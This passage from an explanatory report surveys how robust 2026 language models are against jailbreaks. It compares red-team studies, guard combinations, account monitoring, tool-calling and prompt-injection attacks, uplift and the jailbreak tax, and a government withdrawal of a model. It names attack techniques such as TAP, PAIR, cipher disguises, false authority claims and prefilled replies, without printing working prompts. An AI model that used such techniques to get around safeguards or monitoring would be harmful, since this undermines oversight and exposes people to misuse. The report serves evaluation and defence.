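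At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology so that it could release the model for other uses sooner. In August, it rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People could then get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

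Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a miss rate with the 85% figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement rather than accepting more risk. The company later chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but says Fable 5.1's safeguards still caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

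### Monitoring accounts

Classifiers that check one conversation at a time can't detect a task spread across several. For Fable 5 and similarly capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' data, to look for attacks that span many requests. OpenAI uses a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers higher-risk and gives the systems that monitor those accounts more context.

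Such monitoring may detect an attack only after the model has helped with it, and it still depends on linking the attacker's accounts. Keeping the data can also deter outside evaluators. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to officially evaluate Fable 5 because its secret questions would have remained on Anthropic's servers.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

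A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only against old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers conclude that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, can change methods and has plenty of computing power. They also recommend including skilled people in the testing, who still find attacks that programs miss. Researchers studying altered pictures had learned much the same thing years earlier, when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke newly published defences.

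By this standard, Anthropic's human tests are better evidence than its automated ones. The testers of the 2025 prototype knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed. The automated test that found a fall in the success rate from 86% to 4.4% used 10,000 prompts. Some were designed to get around classifiers, but none could be revised after a refusal.

A hosted service may not need to withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before they succeed. A defence that fails after a week of constant attempts could still be useful if the provider closes the attacker's account on the first day. A developer who relies on early detection has to test the monitoring as well as the classifier.

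### Combining defences

Luo and Han's study, published in September 2026, compared 19 attacks and 15 defences under common rules. All attacks used a single message, and attacks of the same type had the same query budget. The defences included guards that block inputs, guards that block outputs, and changes to the prompt that remind or instruct the model to be safe. The researchers chose five effective attacks and measured how much each defence reduced their success rates on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

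The best single input guard reduced success by 79.9% on average, and the best single output guard by 70.8%. Changing the prompt reduced it by 18.1% at best. Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs. In the table, usefulness is how often a judge model preferred the defended model's answers to those of a reference model. False alarms are refusals by GPT-5.4 mini on 250 harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious.

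| Combination | Reduction in success | Loss of usefulness | Added delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a prompt change and three output guards | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 s | 7.6% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 s | 8.0% |
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | 9.6% | none | 1.2% |

If an attack had worked on 80 of 100 requests, a 97.4% reduction would leave it working on about two, and an 86.7% reduction on about 11. More guards helped, though two small ones achieved most of the reduction. The three combinations reduced success by 84.8% to 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in tests that used mostly different requests.

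The guards would probably reduce a determined attacker's success by less than these results suggest. Luo and Han selected attacks that had succeeded against undefended models, and didn't adapt them to the guards. They also left out conversations of several messages, in which human attackers have done especially well against other defences. The results are more useful for choosing between guards than for predicting how often a real attack would fail.

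The study provides little evidence on how much an extra guard would protect the strongest closed models, because their built-in safeguards had already brought the attacks' success close to zero in trial runs. Providers may also tighten the safeguards on an account that keeps sending harmful requests, so a researcher who repeats the experiment could be testing a different system.

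## How robust are the models of 2026?

The best-defended models of 2026 refuse almost all plainly worded harmful requests and most disguised ones, but testers still get some harmful answers from them. The number depends on the model, the subject and the tester's effort. Some other leading models are much easier to get harmful answers from.

### 7,826 harmful requests

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). The test used 7,826 harmful requests from ten areas, including cybersecurity, child safety, fraud, privacy and copyright. An open model that no longer refused anything wrote the attacks and had only black-box access to the targets.

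There were four families of attack. Two of them, TAP and PAIR, rewrite their prompts in response to the target's replies. The third sends a single persuasive message without feedback from the target, and the fourth uses fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates.

A quick scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then assessed each flagged reply, and Franco counted it as a success only if at least four rated it harmful.

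| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Single persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only TAP and the persuasive messages covered every request on all three models, so the last row, which covers 15,652 attacks on each model, is the fairest comparison. A TAP search counts as one attack even though it may send many messages, so the figures are success rates per request for a fixed size of search.

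The fixed disguises rarely worked. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. TAP's successes usually came early, and just over half of those against the two Fable models came in the first round. Chao and colleagues saw the same pattern with PAIR in 2023.

### How much the judges matter

Four of the five judges each rated between 58% and 67% of the flagged replies harmful. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% harmful. A reply that Gemini did not rate harmful could still count, but only if the other four judges all rated it harmful.

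Franco kept every vote and recalculated the results with different thresholds. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate at all of them, but the order of the other two models changed with the threshold. When one vote was enough, Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1, at 10.4% against 9.9%. When all five judges had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate was about three times that of Opus 4.8, at 4.1% against 1.4%.

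The first version of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used a majority vote of three judges. One judge accepted 99–100% of the flagged replies, so a reply usually needed only one more vote for a majority. The strongest attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 11% of the time in that version and 8.5% in the revised one.

The judges assessed only the replies that the quick scorer had flagged, so the study missed any harmful reply that the scorer did not flag. People checked only small samples of the replies. In one sample from Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies began with a refusal or a warning but then gave the harmful material, so a judge that read only the opening would have misclassified them.

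### Does Fable 5 resist attacks or just answer less?

Fable 5 returned empty replies to 44% of the attacks in the combined comparison, Fable 5.1 to 24%, and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Empty replies can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated the success rates without them.

| Attack, empty replies excluded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single persuasive message | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

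On this measure, TAP works about equally well against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco concludes that the three models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, and that much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes from answering less often.

The second table compares the models on different prompts, because each model left a different set unanswered. If Fable 5 mostly gave empty replies to prompts that would otherwise have drawn harmful outputs, those replies were a successful defence. An empty reply gives an attacker nothing useful, so the first table is the better guide to what an attacker can get, and the second helps explain why. Some empty replies may have come from safeguards around the model rather than from the model itself.

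### Different models fail on different subjects

Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical subjects. Attacks succeeded on 9.2% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests that an attacker could present as research or professional work. Its highest attack success rate was 45.6%, on requests about psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three overall, but it gave harmful answers to 21.7% of attacks about misinformation, more than either of the others.

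Fable 5.1 was also better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests, where TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A company's product could therefore become safer on one subject and less safe on another when the company moves to the next version of a model, even if it changes nothing else.

### Was Fable 5.1 really a step back?

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious weakness because the attacker changed too. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a modified Qwen3 32B. When Fable 5.1 came out some months later, stronger attackers existed, and Franco switched to a modified Qwen3.8 27B. In the TAP runs, this newer model also scored the replies to guide the search. Fable 5.1's higher rates might therefore partly reflect a better attacker.

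Franco argues that a better attacker should do better everywhere, but success on child safety fell. Franco also states that the gap between the two Fable models under TAP is exactly zero once empty replies are excluded, but the study's own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. That gap is still far smaller than the one for persuasion, so a better attacker could explain the results only if it had improved at persuasion in particular, which is possible because the two attackers are different models. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this and claims only that the direction of the change is reliable.

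Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that, in the company's own tests, the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The AI4I study doesn't cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

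### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which measures the robustness of four models by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

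The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a program that recombined the parts automatically. They then sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under the same conditions.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |

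The cost for Grok 4.5 was only $24 for cyberattacks alone. The program found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked reliably against the two weaker models.

The cost of finding a universal adversarial input depends on the cost of each trial and how often one succeeds. If a trial costs ten cents and one candidate in 580 is universal, an attacker will spend $58 on average. No candidate worked against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so $14,000 is only an estimated minimum for those models, and the true cost might be far higher.

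The estimates apply to an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's program, and they might be lower for somebody using a different method. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of the test, so it describes a good result as a minimum standard and doesn't certify any model as secure.

The result is most useful as a comparison, because all four models faced the same attacks. The weaknesses FAR.AI found were of known types that other developers already had defences against. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so the strong safeguards on Fable 5 give limited protection against harms that Grok 4.5 could help with just as well.

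### How can a model have no universal jailbreak but hundreds of harmful answers?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but AI4I got 620 harmful replies from it. Both can be true because a model can give many harmful replies even if no single jailbreak works across most harmful requests.

Suppose a paint shop's assistant must not answer a set of 100 questions. A tester searches for a separate trick for each question and gets three answers, using a story for the first, flattery for the second and a false excuse for the third. None of these three tricks works on the other 97 questions. AI4I would report a success rate of 3%, and FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreak. At a 3% success rate, a tester with thousands of questions would get hundreds of answers.

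The studies also covered different subjects. FAR.AI tested requests about weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have concentrated their safeguards. AI4I's requests also included insults, trademark misuse and financial advice, which a provider may handle only through the model's ordinary training. Only four of AI4I's TAP and persuasion attacks on Fable 5 succeeded on cybersecurity requests.

The same thing happened with Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that its testers found no jailbreak of critical severity, while AI4I collected 1,282 harmful replies. Developers and their critics can also disagree about a single result. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one such case, in which Anthropic disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch.

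Which measure matters more depends on what the attacker needs. One success is enough for someone who wants a single abusive message, but someone who wants help with a long technical project needs many particular answers. If each search independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of getting ten particular answers would be about one in ten trillion. With a jailbreak that worked 75% of the time, the chance of getting all ten answers on the first try would be about 6%, and the attacker could retry the questions that failed. Real questions in a project are related, so the true difference would be smaller, but a reusable technique is still much more dangerous than scattered lucky successes.

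These success rates are the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. Franco warns that, with millions of conversations a day, such rates would mean a steady stream of harmful answers, but that would follow only if many of those conversations were attacks.

### How long do experts need?

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a team that attacks the safeguards of leading models and helps developers fix the weaknesses it finds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the GPT-5 period, Davies measured robustness by how long the team took to find a universal jailbreak. The team defines this as a technique that gets accurate help throughout a harmful process with many steps, a different standard from FAR.AI's.

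| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The team had broken every model it had tried. Davies still regards the change from ten minutes to seven hours as real progress. The two times aren't quite comparable, though, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes leave out the time somebody else had spent inventing it. Davies also describes hours as a rough measure.

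Public claims about jailbreaks conflict partly because models resist them better on some subjects than on others. A developer can truthfully report that its model is hard to jailbreak on biological weapons, while someone else posts an offensive reply that they got from the same model in ten minutes.

Davies attributes most of the improvement to developers' investment in classifiers and special training. In a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly more robust. This fits the early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than Panfilov and colleagues' curve predicted. Developers therefore can't rely on greater capability alone to make their models robust.

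### Developers' own figures

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths.

A change like this can look larger than it is if the test favours the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Suppose the paint shop collects 100 questions that made last year's assistant say "purple" and tries them on this year's. The old assistant is bound to do badly because the shop chose questions it had already failed. The new one may do better even if just as many other questions would make it say "purple".

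OpenAI tried to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks used in its training. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. In another test, attackers could hold a conversation and change their approach after each reply, and a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, although the attackers were quite different from the ones it had trained against. This result is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the results on the fixed prompts.

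These tests also left out the classifiers that protect the public version, and OpenAI chose prompts that were especially hard for its older models. Both choices help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol could fail 41% of OpenAI's cyber tests and still withstand FAR.AI's.

### One message or a whole conversation?

A model that resists single messages may still produce harmful output over a conversation. At Cisco, which sells network and security products, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for *Proprietary Problems*. Each model received 2,006 single messages and, on average, about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on six of the models.

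| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost equally often against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would miss this difference.

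Attacks on Nova 2 Lite and Amazon's two other models in the study succeeded less often in conversations than in single messages. The extra turns probably did not make the attackers less effective. The single messages and the conversations covered different mixes of subjects, and Cisco's researchers had deliberately included prompts that were likely to succeed, so some of the difference between the columns may come from the requests rather than the number of turns. The conversation rates are also less certain than the number of attacks suggests, because conversations averaged almost five attacks each, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together.

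The two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast allow a cleaner comparison because the test differed only in whether reasoning was on. Turning it on cut the success rate of jailbreak conversations by more than half. A company that turned reasoning off to save time or money might not realise that it was also making the model easier to jailbreak.

The conversations used five strategies, but results varied much more between models than between strategies. On average, role play succeeded most often, at 29.9%, and Crescendo least often, at 20.0%. Crescendo had done far better when Russinovich and colleagues tried it by hand, but they could reword refused messages.

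Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. They also used the success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them. The most recent models in the study are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it provides little evidence about models released since the summer.

### Models that use tools

An agent can run code, search files or send messages by passing instructions to tools in a structured format. A model that has learned to refuse in ordinary conversation may refuse less reliably in that format, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

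*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) describes an attack through tool-calling interfaces that succeeded on 72% to 86% of harmful requests to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Cisco's test, conversational attacks on the same version of Sonnet succeeded 13% of the time. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap doesn't measure how much the interface matters, but it does show that a low rate in one kind of test may not carry over to another. The models attacked are also older than those that have done best in 2026.

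Getting an agent to carry out a long harmful task can be harder than getting one harmful answer, because a long task gives the model and its safeguards more chances to detect misuse. Anthropic had outside groups attack the cybersecurity protections of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. The UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single question about a cyberattack, and two days to extend the technique to multi-step agent tasks. Two days is still a short time for a well-funded group.

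People who evaluate agents also have to decide whether the results are dangerous. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because attackers use models that way, and then asking security experts to examine what the agent built.

Agents also face indirect prompt injection from third parties. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large in both tests, but an attacker who can plant the same text on many web pages may get far more than 15 attempts.

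### Open and closed models

Closed models have done better than open ones in several direct comparisons. In the Scale AI test of cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues found that the most permissive open model gave usable help 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. Every prompt was a single message, so the test may understate what a persistent attacker could get.

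A model that refuses every plain request may still be easy to attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but when the researchers tried three simple attacks, the success rate was between 98% and 100% in every domain.

| Attack | Success rate | Time the attacker needed |
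|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The first attack had circulated on social media as a way to jailbreak DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

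The same model had looked robust in the MLCommons benchmark, where it gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. MLCommons used a fixed set of attacks, while FAR.AI's researchers searched for attacks that would work on this model, as a real attacker would.

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't make it robust. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both closed, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for them at a cost of less than $300. Keeping a model closed does let its developer add classifiers, watch accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once, but developers differ a great deal in how well they do these things.

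DeepSeek can do some of this on its own service, where FAR.AI ran its test, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that a jailbreak for one of those copies will keep working indefinitely. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so the robustness of those refusals matters most on services that host the model for other people. Users of those services can't change the weights, and the host can add its own protections.

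## How serious is a given jailbreak?

A successful jailbreak is dangerous only if the reply is correct, helps someone do harm, and gives them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Suppose a customer gets past the paint shop's ban and the assistant says that red and blue make green. That answer is wrong, so it doesn't help the customer. If the assistant says "purple", the answer is right but still worth very little, because the customer could easily have found it elsewhere.

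This extra help is called uplift. Brown and colleagues measured it against what a weak model could do alone. A real attacker can also use search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software, so it is fairer to compare against the best other tools available.

If an attacker would succeed 60% of the time with the jailbroken model and 55% without it, the uplift is five percentage points, even if the jailbreak always gets a reply. Uplift also depends on the attacker, since a beginner may gain a lot from an explanation an expert already knows.

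### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about things like bombs, and the model refused most of these without further training. To make sure the rewording hadn't spoiled the problems, they also wrote versions about things like unicorns and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

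The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Jailbroken accuracy counts only cases where the attack got an answer. If a model normally gets 90% of problems right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The tax varied widely across the eight attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, but only about 8% of the answers it gave under PAIR were right, a relative drop of about 91%. Many-shot jailbreaking and retraining the model to answer again reduced its accuracy only slightly. PAIR's rewriting can lose details of the problem, but attacks that left the question unchanged sometimes caused mistakes too. In one case, a many-shot prompt drew a detailed solution to a problem about a smuggler's pay, but the model applied some of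 the pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge that checked only for a detailed, compliant reply would have counted this as a success.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced the accuracy of the model's answers. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose one attack gets a model to answer 99 out of 100 questions, but only 10% of the answers are right, while another gets it to answer 20, and 75% are right. The second attack has a much lower success rate but yields 15 correct answers, compared with about 10 for the first.

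### Do stronger models keep their abilities?

The tax in that study was about as high for the larger Llama models as for the smaller ones. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in Anthropic's models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers, to harmless questions from five biology tests. For each jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would.

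Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every test. An attacker would therefore have done better with the jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that answered without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference arose because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a cipher, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. But the collection left out PAIR and TAP, which had some of the highest taxes in the earlier study, so the low average for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that it would keep its accuracy under them.

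Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on a graduate-level science test and 12.0% on a test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. A jailbreak might therefore harm performance more on a long project than on a single answer, though the experiment was small.

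Most of these jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, but one automated attack usually did, and it lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. That seems right for strong models, even though the study covered only one company's models and used harmless questions instead of dangerous ones.

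### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about uplift took two of the world's most capable models offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

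Within two days, Amazon researchers had found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They suggested raising it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were also a concern. At least five other companies also contacted officials, Axios reports.

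Accounts of June 12 differ. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. In a letter shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

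The government didn't publish the order. The Commerce Department probably used its power to tell a single company, in a private letter, that it needs an export licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Commerce's powers were not designed for AI systems that people use over the internet.

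Anthropic then trained a new classifier with the government and reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) confirms in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 returned the next day.

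### How dangerous was Amazon's finding?

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. She calls the behaviour essential for people who defend software, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it (Kahn 2026, *'Fix this code'*). About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They agreed that Anthropic's most powerful models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws,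 but said other models could do this too.

These arguments are convincing about the outputs in the report, but less so about what else the technique might have produced. In a review passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the test code contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. Such a test can show that the safeguards let a request through, but not whether the same approach would also have found obscure flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique abilities. It was in the best position to know, but also had the most to lose from the opposite conclusion.

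The administration seems to have worried about what the underlying model could do. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any way past Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, even if the first outputs are ordinary. Another source complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. That complaint about the company's response could be fair even if the finding was minor.

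In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the order before Congress. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that agencies outside Commerce hadn't formally reviewed the order, and that the law didn't require them to. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the government tested the technique on harder code.

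The response looks inconsistent with an earlier case. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The US government had never restricted a leading model in this way before June, so that broader jailbreak hadn't led to a similar order. A narrow technique for a more capable model could still be more dangerous, but there was no agreed way to compare them.

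Moussouris also predicted that Anthropic couldn't fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier partly supports this prediction, since it also flags more harmless coding.

### A public claim in the same week

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator started a separate dispute by claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's system prompt.

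Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information from public sources. It also said Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it had refused in conversation. The separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms were still working, and a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past them to obtain dangerous material.

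Part of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". If it means getting a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, a few of the screenshots may well have shown one. Anthropic used a narrower meaning, in which a true jailbreak must also get past the main safeguards and meaningfully help someone cause serious harm. The company may have been right that the answers were harmless, but building severity into the definition makes it harder to report a jailbreak that is real but minor.

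### The draft severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
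| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of target and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak might take great skill to use and still produce only beginner's material. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who can't pick out the few good answers still needs an expert who can. Assessors can take the jailbreak tax into account by lowering the capability gain in this way.

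They add up the four scores to get a provisional level:

- CJS-0, none or informational
- CJS-1, low
- CJS-2, medium
- CJS-3, high
- CJS-4, critical

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a public prompt disabling a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a tutorial example of a common attack gets CJS-0.

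If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level, and assessors may assign a higher one if they think the total understates the danger.

The power to raise a level matters because adding scores can understate a serious jailbreak. The maximum score for capability gain is four points. A secret, difficult technique that finds one devastating flaw could score those four points and nothing else, while a technique that barely helps could score points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic therefore lists a severe individual output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, as a reason to raise the level. Another reason is that the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

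### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging tool used by a vast number of programs. The example assumes that a jailbroken model found the flaw in December 2021 and that no other tool could have done so then. The capability gain would have been large. After scoring the other axes, assessors could have raised the level because the flaw was so widespread.

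Now suppose that somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets exactly the same output. The flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker could have got the output from a free tool. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the finding is CJS-0.

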